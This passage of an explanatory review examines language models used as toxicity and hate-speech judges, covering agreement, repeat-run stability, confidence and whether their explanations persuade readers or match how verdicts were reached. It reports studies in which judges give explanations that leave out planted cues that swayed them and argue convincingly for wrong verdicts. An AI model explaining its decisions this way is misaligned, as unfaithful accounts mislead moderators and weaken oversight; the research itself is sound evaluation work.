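More detailed definitions can make models agree more often. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with other models on real chatbot conversations, first using a short definition of each kind of harm and then a much longer one with explicit exclusions. In one comparison, disagreements about hate speech fell from 12.1 to 1.9 per 1,000 conversations. Both rates are low partly because hate speech is rare in such conversations, and 1.9 disagreements would still be a lot if only five conversations in 1,000 contained hate speech.

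Smaller models had more trouble with the long definitions. In 93% of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano and Opus disagreed about whether a conversation was harmful in any way, Nano flagged it and Opus did not. Nano tended to match harmful keywords and ignore the exclusions, for example by treating a discussion of stereotypes as hate speech.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, all four judges were wrong about the same 26 sentences. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) measures agreement on a related task, judging replies to hate speech. When choosing the more coherent of two replies, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B agreed strongly (Cohen's kappa = 0.764), but OLMo's agreement with human experts was only 0.214. When the models scored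 replies one at a time, OLMo's average agreement with other models was also low, at 0.118, partly because many of those models gave every reply the same score.

A majority vote among models helps only if most of them are good judges. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) ran three small models on HateXplain and two other datasets, with no definition in the prompt and with settings meant to make the output deterministic. On HateXplain, kappa with the human majority was 0.34 for Mistral Nemo, 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for a small DeepSeek model. The three models' majority vote scored 0.03, because the two weak judges could outvote the better one. By contrast, in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where all the judges were strong, combining three models cut the average error by about a third.

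The setup probably explains some of Piot and colleagues' poor results. They compressed the models to save memory and limited each answer to one word, "True" or "False", which prevented the DeepSeek model from reasoning as it had been trained to do. Llama 3.1 8B has done much better in other tests of toxicity and offensiveness. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can give the same answers each time and be barely better than chance.

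### Models with and without safety training

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that "uncensored" models, which have little of the training that makes other models avoid harmful content, were worse at judging hate speech than more heavily aligned models. They scored 64.1% on the paper's measure of strict accuracy, against 69.0% for the aligned models. The study used political personas and both explicit and implicit hate speech to test whether uncensored models would be more objective because they have not learned to react to sensitive topics.

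Personas influenced the uncensored models more. Resistance to personas helps a platform if it stops other instructions in the prompt from changing the moderation standard. But a resistant model isn't necessarily neutral, since it may apply the same political leaning every time. It would also be a poor choice for anyone who wants the judge to represent different readers.

Both kinds of model misread irony, varied considerably in performance between target groups, and were so overconfident that Selvaganapathy and Nasim call their self-reported certainty unreliable. The aligned models' higher accuracy therefore doesn't make them fair or safe to leave unsupervised.

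The researchers attribute the differences to "censorship-as-deployed", not to safety alignment alone. They compared finished models, which can differ in size, training data and built-in restrictions as well as in safety training. To isolate the effect of alignment, a researcher would need to give the same prompts to two copies of a model that differed only in safety training.

The revision of *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* is another reason for caution. The 2025 version gave the aligned models 78.7% and the uncensored ones 64.1%, a gap of 14.6 points. The published version keeps the 64.1% figure, but the gap is now 4.9 points. The earlier version also presented safety alignment as the cause of the resistance to personas, whereas the published one reports only an association.

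### Asking the same model again

The temperature setting determines how closely the software follows the model's probabilities when it picks the next word. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the chance of picking "yes" at temperature T is

P(yes at T) = P(yes)^(1/T) / (P(yes)^(1/T) + P(no)^(1/T))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for the comment about hiring women. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in 55% of runs, and two runs disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). At 0.1, it answers "yes" 88% of the time. At 0, the software picks the more probable word, so the answer should always be "yes".

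Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but leaves the model's uncertainty unchanged. It also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change how numbers are rounded. In some models, it can also change which parts of the network handle a request. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse the verdict. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one changed word can change the rest of the response.

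Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests these mechanisms as likely causes but doesn't test them. Ayyagari had four judges, all on Google's cloud platform, choose between chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking of chatbots, but in moderation a single changed verdict could still get a user's post removed.

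Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute didn't set the temperature, so the model provider used its default of 1. For items near the boundary between pass and fail, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed across 20 runs. With the temperature at zero, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the setting, so users of those models can't apply this partial remedy.

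### How stable are toxicity verdicts?

Few researchers have repeated toxicity judgments. Fasching and Lelkes tested their four language models on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences with ten different prompts, and repeated each combination ten times. Within each model, Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9 for both scores and yes/no verdicts. This is high, especially given how much rewording has changed verdicts in other studies, but most of their template sentences are blatant. Results would probably be less stable for comments that people disagree about.

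In their main experiment, Ocampo and colleagues used a related but harder task. Twelve models labelled claims from forum messages as worth fact-checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual, three times each at a temperature of 1. In the least stable case, the model gave the same label all three times for 70.7% of claims. In their hate speech test, macro-F1 varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.018 when the models received only the message. But F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change. For example, if a judge corrects ten misses in the second run but makes ten new ones, 20 users receive a different verdict.

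A common measure of instability for a single comment is the flip rate, the share of runs that don't give the most common answer:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common answer / all runs)

If a model judges the same comment ten times and calls it "toxic" seven times and "harmless" three times, its flip rate is 30%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of chatbot answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was about 14%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of difficult questions caused most of the instability. The order of the answers also changed between runs, which may have caused some of the flips. That problem doesn't arise when a judge reads a single comment.

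Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The number depends heavily on the comment. If a model answers "toxic" in 80% of runs, a vote of 11 returns "toxic" about 99% of the time, but this falls to 63% if the model answers "toxic" in 55% of runs. The vote only estimates the model's usual answer, which can still be wrong.

Human labels aren't perfectly stable either, as Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) point out for hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. A fair test therefore compares a judge's consistency across repeat runs with that of people who label the same comments twice, not with perfect repeatability.

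### Using confidence to decide what people review

A platform whose moderators can't check every verdict would like them to check the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 comments and moderators can review 200. If the 200 least confident verdicts contain 70 of the mistakes, the other 800 contain 30, an error rate of 3.75%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the 200 will contain about 20 mistakes, and the error rate among the rest will stay at about 10%.

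Confidence is useful for choosing which comments to review only if it is higher for verdicts that are more likely to be correct. A judge that reports 90% confidence for every comment would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but its confidence would be no help in choosing among them. The older models in Zhang and colleagues' study came close to this, because their stated confidence stayed in a narrow range however difficult the comments were.

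*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports mixed results for confidence in newer systems. Confidence was useful for selecting cases from Jev, whose high-confidence verdicts were consistently more accurate than its verdicts overall. Laya had competitive probability scores on one hate speech test, but its confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A platform therefore has to test the confidence of the model it uses. Wang and Song's results also show that a model can have good overall separation and still make confident mistakes about one group.

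Calibration matters when a platform weighs the cost of human review against the cost of wrong verdicts. If a review costs $0.50 and a wrong verdict costs $5 (invented figures), the platform should send a comment to a moderator whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. If an overconfident model gives a 2% chance of error when the real figure is 20%, comments that moderators should have checked would not reach them.

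Token probabilities can be badly overconfident too. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) measured how much the probabilities of Llama 3 8B had to be softened to match its accuracy on HateCheck. Without a definition in the prompt, the best temperature was 3.1, which turns a probability of 99% into about 81%. With Reddit's hate speech rule as the definition, it was 5.0, which turns 99% into about 71%. Santos also reports that definitions made the verdicts less consistent. But the repeated verdicts were drawn at random from these softened probabilities instead of by rerunning the model, so much of the extra inconsistency may come from the higher temperatures.

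In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), three small models generally had high confidence in their verdicts on political tweets and leaned strongly towards "offensive". Gemma 3 4B gave "offensive" a probability above 0.5 in 2,621 of 3,564 cases, even though some prompts gave it a persona that plays down offensiveness. If moderators reviewed only its uncertain verdicts, they would not check most of these "offensive" verdicts.

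Disagreement between repeated runs is another possible signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests this with seven open models, which labelled 100 texts from each of 14 studies, ten times per text, at a temperature of 1. Some models changed their labels more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but for others the signal was much less informative. The Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models changed their labels far less often than Llama 3.1 8B. A model that rarely changes its labels gives moderators few cases to review, even if those labels are wrong.

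*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate classifier that combines several signals to estimate how likely the judge's verdict is to be right, and uses that estimate to decide when human review is worth the cost. Training the classifier requires examples of the judge's past verdicts with correct labels, so the overall system needs labelled data even if the judge itself is zero-shot.

Ocampo and colleagues had one expert label every claim alongside the model, and a second expert decide whenever the first expert and the model disagreed or the model gave three different labels. The final labels agreed well with those from a fully human process (kappa = 0.80), although both processes used the first expert's labels, which must have raised the figure. The second expert reviewed 47% of the claims, siding with the first expert in 78% of those cases and with the model in 18%. The method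 takes less labour than employing three or four annotators, but a person must still read every claim, which isn't possible on a platform with millions of comments a day.

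## Do the explanations convince people and match human reasons?

A moderator who reviews a verdict often also sees the judge's rationale. A plausible rationale can help the moderator understand a correct verdict, but it can also make a wrong one look right. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing a rationale with the reasons people gave for the same comment or by asking readers what they think of the rationale. Neither method shows whether the rationale is faithful.

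### Comparing marked words

If a judge explains its verdict by marking words, researchers can count how many of those words human annotators also marked. Suppose that in "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", annotators marked "lower", "our", "standards" and "women", and the judge marked "standards to hire more women". Two of the judge's five words match.

- Precision is 2/5 = 0.40, the share of the judge's words that the annotators marked.
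- Recall is 2/4 = 0.50, the share of the annotators' words that the judge found.
- F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44.

A judge that marked all nine words would score higher, with a recall of 1, a precision of 4/9 and an F1 of 0.62, even though marking every word doesn't explain the judgment. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) adds that overlap doesn't show whether an explanation identifies the right target group. Overlap also works poorly for implicit hate, because the stereotype in the hiring comment isn't contained in any particular word. This may be one reason prompted models did worse at finding toxic words in TRuST than at judging toxicity.

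### Comparing free text with a human-written reason

Annotators of the Implicit Hate corpus and the Social Bias Inference Corpus wrote down what a post implies, and researchers can compare a judge's explanation with that statement. Suppose an annotator wrote "women are less qualified". The explanation "female applicants can't meet the usual bar" means much the same but shares no words with it. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, would give a higher score to "women are more qualified", which means the opposite but shares three of the four words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it handles synonyms better. *From Detection to Explanation* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) used six such measures because it is hard for one to capture everything that matters.

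The human statement may also be a poor explanation. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a joke that reads "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton". The annotation is "black folks are slaves", which makes sense only to someone who already knows that "dark" refers to Black people and that enslaved people picked cotton. A rationale that spelled out these links would be more useful to a reader but less similar to the annotation.

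### GPT-3 argues both sides

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 2,400 people in the United States. Readers rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for fluency (grammar and structure), informativeness (whether it added background or context), persuasiveness and soundness (whether it seemed valid and logical). They also rated how hateful the tweet was.

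The test used 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 for each possible split of the three original annotators' votes between "hateful" and "normal". The researchers told GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one explanation always defended the wrong label. They used a direct prompt and one that added "Let's think step-by-step". A third prompt asked only for the tweet's context. Every prompt included four worked examples.

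This gave eight conditions, including one with no explanation and two that showed both arguments side by side. Three people judged each tweet in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one round of the survey. The table shows average ratings, with tweets grouped by their HateXplain label.

| Explanation shown | Persuasiveness, non-hateful tweets | Hatefulness, non-hateful tweets | Persuasiveness, hateful tweets | Hatefulness, hateful tweets |
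|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.16 | – | 3.96 |
| Direct, "hateful" | 3.37 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.94 |
| Direct, "not hateful" | 3.03 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 3.57 |
| Direct, both | 3.20 | 3.14 | 3.19 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.38 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 3.21 | 2.69 | 2.79 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both | 3.21 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.71 | 2.82 | 1.86 | 4.05 |

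Wang and colleagues call the explanations high quality, although most of the ratings on all four criteria fell between 3 and 4. More importantly, direct explanations moved readers' judgements towards the label being explained. On a five-point scale, readers rated non-hateful tweets 3.64 for hatefulness with an explanation of why they were hateful and 2.73 with an explanation of why they were not. Readers also found the wrong explanation of these tweets more persuasive than the right one (3.37 against 3.03). The researchers attribute this to the slurs in many tweets labelled non-hateful, which make it easier to argue that the tweets are hateful.

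Step-by-step explanations persuaded readers mainly when the explanations were right. Arguing that a tweet was hateful raised its score by 0.43 if it was hateful, but by only 0.09 if it was not. This may be because defending a wrong verdict takes a convoluted argument, and its weaknesses are easier to see when the steps are written out.

Readers' ratings of how persuasive an explanation was did not reliably predict its effect on them. For non-hateful tweets, direct and step-by-step arguments for "hateful" got similar ratings, yet the direct arguments raised the hatefulness score five times as much. Context-only explanations seemed the least persuasive but still lowered the score of non-hateful tweets by 0.34. Asking readers only whether an explanation is convincing would miss these effects.

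One tweet, labelled non-hateful, said that people should ban Nazis before worrying about its author's tweets. Three readers who saw no explanation rated its hatefulness at 2, 2 and 4. Three others read GPT-3's claim that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology" and rated it 4, 1 and 4, which reversed the majority. Yet they rated the explanation's persuasiveness at only 2.0 on average.

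Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused readers to misjudge about 20% of tweets. They counted a tweet as misjudged if the majority of readers who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of those who didn't. But the two groups were different people, with only three in each, so their majorities could easily differ by chance. If 80% of the population would call a tweet hateful, two random groups of three would reach different majorities 19% of the time. Much of the 20% could therefore be noise, and the shifts in average scores are better evidence that explanations influence readers.

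Showing both arguments barely changed average scores, and the step-by-step version led to fewer reversed majorities. That version was long, averaging 173 words, and 69 of its 300 readers didn't scroll to the end. Reversals fell further when the researchers excluded those readers, although people who read everything may be more careful in general.

### ChatGPT's explanations of implicit hate

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, asked an early version of ChatGPT to say whether each of 795 tweets from the Implicit Hate corpus was implicitly hateful and to give a one-sentence reason. They asked about each tweet three times and combined the answers. ChatGPT classified 636 tweets (80%) as hateful. Every tweet in the test was labelled implicitly hateful, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

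ChatGPT could produce a fluent reason for any answer. One tweet asked whether identitarianism, a far-right movement, had better prospects than the alt-right. ChatGPT answered "unclear", "yes" and "no" on three occasions, each time with a plausible explanation.

Crowdworkers then judged the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT disagreed with the dataset. "Hateful" counted as 1, "not hateful" as −1 and "not sure" as 0. The average was −0.41 for people who saw only the tweet, −0.52 for those who also saw ChatGPT's explanation and +0.29 for those who saw the human-written implied meaning.

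Huang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary readers tend to side with ChatGPT holds for readers who saw only the tweet, but showing readers the human-written statement reversed the average verdict. The statement may have supplied context that readers lacked, or led them to read a hateful meaning into an ambiguous tweet.

The evidence that ChatGPT's explanations reinforced readers' opinions is weaker. The paper describes the change from −0.41 to −0.52 as highly significant, but the test statistic it reports, −13.75, is too large for such a small difference when each score is the average of three votes. That statistic would fit the difference of 0.81 between the two groups that read explanations.

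On a separate sample of 100 tweets, readers rated ChatGPT's explanations clearer than the human-written ones (5.39 against 4.68 out of 7) and about equally informative. The human explanations were short notes for a dataset, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT explains hate speech better than a person who is trying to explain it.

### Human evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026), 18 people from organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety rated explanations of tweets in three languages. The explanations came from a system that combines a language model's judgement with a dictionary of derogatory terms, so it has more help than an ordinary zero-shot judge. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the content rating covers whether an explanation is relevant, complete and correct.

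| Language | Model | Precision | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.92 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English | Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French | Llama-based | 0.92 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Explanations of wrong verdicts got lower content ratings but were still fluent, so fluency was little help in spotting mistakes. They tended to include extra details to justify the verdict, and some exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. Liartis and colleagues partly attribute the low Greek ratings to false alarms, but other factors must also matter, because the Llama-based systems had the same precision in English and Greek but very different content ratings.

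These raters seem to have been harder to mislead than the readers of GPT-3's explanations. They had experience with hate speech and had also labelled the tweets, so many may have formed an opinion before they read the explanation.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues surveyed 15 people who work in AI and collected 4,101 answers, including ratings of how well explanations from several open models, all now old, matched a reference. They found the models unsuitable for producing plausible explanations without further training. A version of Llama 2 that they trained with background knowledge, such as encyclopedia entries and the histories of slurs, agreed with human judgement 48.76% better on average. But the reference explanations follow a fixed template that the trained model had learned, so some of the improvement may come from matching the format.

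Hu and Lee propose an automatic score for explanations, from 0 to 1. An explanation scores higher if it states a conclusion, quotes words that affect the verdict, names a protected group and is consistent. Three experts reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations and judged whether the posts were hateful. When GPT-4o's verdict differed from the dataset's label, the experts agreed with GPT-4o 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% otherwise.

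Hu and Lee suggest using high explanation scores to find labels that may be wrong. But the experts saw the model's verdict and explanation while they judged the post, so a good explanation could have persuaded them. A high score also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 0.90 on HateCheck and 0.91 on a Chinese dataset, but its verdicts were 92% accurate on the first and 69% accurate on the second. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect score goes to the explanation that a post is hateful because it contains "white trash", a slur against White people. The post uses the phrase to insult the Ku Klux Klan, and the dataset labels it non-hateful.

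No human evaluation seems to have compared how plausible people find explanations for sentences about different target groups. An average rating could hide differences between groups. For example, readers might accept "personal dislike" as a reason to excuse hostility towards women, as some of the judges in Wang and Song's test did. A fair comparison would have people rate explanations of the same sentence with only the group changed.

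### Explanations as training data

Explanations can also help train small classifiers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain step by step whether posts were offensive, then trained Google's T5 and Flan-T5 models and GPT-2 to produce the correct label and the explanation. In one version GPT-3.5 saw only the post, and in the other it also saw human notes on the target and the implied meaning. The table shows the accuracy of Flan-T5-large. For the last two columns, the model was trained only on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

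| Training material | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit Hate | HateXplain | Learning from the Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.7% | 78.4% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Labels and human notes | 83.5% | 80.1% | 68.8% | 64.7% |
| Labels and GPT-3.5 explanations | 85.2% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 68.1% |
| Labels and GPT-3.5 explanations guided by human notes | 84.9% | 81.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |

The explanations added 2 to 4 points over labels alone on the datasets used for training, and more on unfamiliar ones.

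In *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) first improved the explanations with a method that resembles a decision tree. The model judges a comment under a general definition of toxicity. If the model's confidence is low, the system uses its explanation to choose a narrower category, such as hate speech, and prompts the model again with a more detailed definition. This made ChatGPT 2 to 3 points more accurate than ordinary step-by-step prompting on three datasets.

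The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on human labels and these explanations. They highlight a gain of 16.9 points over ChatGPT on the Learning from the Worst dataset, but training on labels alone produced a gain of 15.5. Across the three datasets, the explanations added between 1.1 and 2.5 points.

Nghiem and Daumé (2024) built *HateCOT*, a collection of 52,137 training examples from eight datasets. Each example pairs a post with an explanation by GPT-3.5, and a post can appear with several explanations. Training on it raised the macro-F1 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 24% on HateCheck, 26% on HateXplain and 10% on Implicit Hate. These gains don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the model also learned from the labels.

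### Why a better classifier doesn't prove the explanations sound

In the HateCOT collection, GPT-3.5 received the human label and had to justify it, even if the label was wrong. Yang et al. and Zhang et al. instead dropped explanations that came with a wrong label, but their filter still keeps explanations that give bad reasons for a correct label.

One joke in Yang and colleagues' training data says that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The human notes describe it as demeaning Black people. GPT-3.5 also called it offensive, but partly because it "perpetuates a harmful stereotype about white people". The filter would accept this explanation because GPT-3.5's label matches the human one.

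An explanation can also help a classifier by revealing the label. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, gave a language model the human-written meanings of implicitly hateful posts without the posts themselves. It classified 98% correctly, the same as when it was given both. With meanings written by a model that wasn't given the label, accuracy was 88% with the post and 78% without it. All the posts in this test were hateful, so the figures don't measure false alarms, but they show that a classifier can use an explanation without checking it against the post.

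The small classifiers from Yang and colleagues write the label before the explanation, so the explanation they write can't affect the label. They may still learn useful associations from the extra text during training. To test whether the reasons matter, researchers could train the classifiers with each post paired with an explanation from a different post with the same label. If accuracy improved just as much, the improvement couldn't be due to sound reasoning in the explanations.

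Evaluations of the explanations were limited. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade explanations of 50 posts that all the compared models had classified correctly, so explanations of wrong verdicts weren't graded. Nghiem and Daumé also relied mainly on GPT-4, which preferred the trained models' explanations in 83% of comparisons. One human made the same choice as GPT-4 in 68% of 150 cases, which Nghiem and Daumé call considerable agreement. Someone who always picked the trained model's explanation would have matched GPT-4 about 83% of the time.

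### What this means for moderators

The strongest argument for giving moderators explanations is that they save time. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations reduced professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%, which would save about 1.5 seconds on a 20-second decision. Generic explanations made no difference, and moderators often ignored them.

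Speed is less useful if moderators accept more mistakes, and a wrong verdict is harder to catch when it comes with a convincing explanation. The moderator has to find the flaw in the explanation, whereas a moderator who sees only a label has to look for a reason and may notice that there isn't one. The risk is greater when a judge explains only the comments it flags, as in Anthropic's example prompt, because moderators never see the case for leaving a comment up. In the GPT-3 experiment, one-sided arguments of this kind made harmless tweets seem more hateful.

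Explanations that persuade moderators to accept wrong flags could make ordinary performance figures look better. In an invented example, a judge flags 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly, and moderators never overturn a correct flag. Moderators who see only the label overturn 70 of the wrong flags. If explanations persuade them to overturn only 55, another 15 comments are wrongly removed, yet moderators' agreement with the judge rises from 93% to 94.5%.

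A platform could reduce this risk by asking moderators to record their own verdict before they see the judge's explanation, although this would probably reduce the time saved. It could also mix in comments the judge is known to have misjudged, show the explanations to only half of the moderators, and compare how many of the judge's mistakes each half catches.

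## Do the explanations show how the verdict was reached?

Suppose a judge flags the comment "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" and explains that it implies women are less qualified. Most readers would accept that reason, but the verdict might have depended only on the word "women", because the model's training text links the word with arguments about sexism. The explanation would then be plausible but not faithful, because it would leave out what led to the verdict. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. "This comment contains the word 'gay'" is a bad reason to call a comment toxic, but it accurately describes why some early classifiers did so.

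Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to separate faithfulness from the other qualities people want in an explanation. They also propose measuring faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. A complete account of a verdict would list every calculation in the network, which nobody could read. Any readable explanation omits nearly all of these calculations, so it should be judged by how well it preserves whatever determined the verdict.

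### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this gives the model no access to the process that produced its verdict. If the label comes first, the model continues from it, and its training favours coherent, helpful-sounding continuations, which is how GPT-3 could argue for opposite verdicts on the same tweet.

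Even when a model writes its explanation first, the label doesn't always follow from it. In one example from *SMARTER*, a Llama model wrote that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, but then labelled it "Normal", so the label didn't come from the stated reason.

When written reasoning does influence an answer, it can make the answer worse. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, gave GPT-3 models questions they had no basis for answering, such as whether a Mormon man or a Hindu man had more than one wife. When told to think step by step, a model reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. Without that instruction, the model correctly chose "Not enough info". The reasoning probably did lead to the answer, so it may be quite faithful, but it relies on a stereotype. The models are old and weren't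 judging toxicity, but the example shows why a faithful explanation isn't necessarily a good one.

### Removing the words that the explanation cites

The most common test of faithfulness removes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the verdict changes. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, uses the two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = p(toxic | whole comment) − p(toxic | comment without the cited words)

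sufficiency = p(toxic | whole comment) − p(toxic | cited words only)

An explanation is faithful if the words it cites produced the verdict. Removing those words should then lower the verdict's probability a lot, giving a high comprehensiveness score, and keeping only those words should hardly lower it, giving a sufficiency score near zero.

Suppose the judge gives the hiring comment a 0.70 probability of being toxic and cites "lower our standards". Removing those words leaves "We shouldn't to hire more women", which gets 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.45, a good score. The cited words alone get 0.15, so sufficiency is 0.55, a poor score because lower is better. The explanation may still be nearly right, because the stereotype depends on mentioning standards and women together.

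Implicit toxicity often works this way, so the test suits it poorly. Herrewijnen and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in such tests, that each part of a text contributes independently to the verdict. The test can also fail when a comment is toxic for two separate reasons, such as a slur and a threat. Removing the slur may leave the verdict unchanged because the threat remains, and the slur will wrongly seem irrelevant.

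Cutting words also damages the sentence. A judge may change its verdict because "We shouldn't to hire more women" is garbled, not because the missing words mattered. A model may also keep its answer after losing words it relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which models still identified a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. They suggest treating an unchanged answer as a sign that the explanation was unfaithful, but the model may have guessed the missing words from the context.

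### Planting a cue

In another test, researchers add something irrelevant to the prompt, check whether it changes the verdict, and then check whether the explanation mentions it. They don't have to damage the text, and they know what caused the change because they added it themselves.

The best-known precedent is a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them step by step without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. The 2026 paper examines whether explanations are also less faithful for some demographic groups than for others. If they are, a moderator using a toxicity judge could rely on its explanations for comments about one group but not another.

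*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to judges. Six models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or of two pieces of creative writing, and gave a brief reason. The researchers added a line about each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the lines, leaving the texts unchanged, and asked again. Each type of task had 100 pairs.

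The table shows some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped. A positive number means the judge favoured the first label named in the second column.

| Judge | Labels | Task | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New / old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New / old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
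| Qwen3 235B | New / old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human / language model | Creative | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated / uneducated | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black / White author | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black / White author | Factual | 0 | 25% |

Most judges hardly ever mentioned the labels in their explanations, even when the labels changed many of their choices. If a label decides 71 choices in 100, far more than 0% of the explanations should mention it, though not all of them, since the other choices would have been the same without it.

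In the last two rows the problem is reversed, as Qwen3 and Gemma often mentioned the author's ethnicity although it had almost no overall effect on their choices. Whether an explanation mentions ethnicity therefore doesn't prove whether ethnicity influenced the choice. Ethnicity may still have affected individual choices, because the shift is a net figure in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

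The explanations left out the author's education partly because the models were asked why the chosen text was better, not what had influenced the choice. An author's education isn't a reason why a text is better. But a moderator who asks why a comment is toxic would likewise not learn what influenced the verdict. None of the tasks involved toxicity, and the models are no longer current. To run an equivalent test for toxicity, researchers could tell a judge that another moderator had already flagged a comment, then check whether the judge flagged it more often and mentioned the earlier flag.

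In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether false labels affected explanations even when they left the verdict unchanged. Five small models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, each labelled as the work of a language model or of an older program. About 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. The figure was 25–35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the higher figures as explanations adapting to the label, but this is weak evidence because explanations unrelated to the labels could score 50% by chance.

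Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy that looks more promising, in which the judge first quotes evidence for each criterion and then scores the summaries using only those notes. When the researchers replaced the false labels with the true ones, ordinary judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts, while judges that had already recorded evidence changed 5–22%. A toxicity judge could likewise write down the target and the implied claim before giving a verdict. This might make the verdict harder to sway, but quoting evidence doesn't prove that the evidence decided the verdict. The researchers describe resistance to cues such as these labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

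### Asking a model whether a verdict was biased

Researchers can also ask a model what it based a verdict on. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* with 4,000 hate speech verdicts by Qwen3-4B on real comments that mention Black or White people. They measured how much swapping the group mentioned changed the probability of each verdict, then asked the same model whether each verdict relied on bias or stereotypes.

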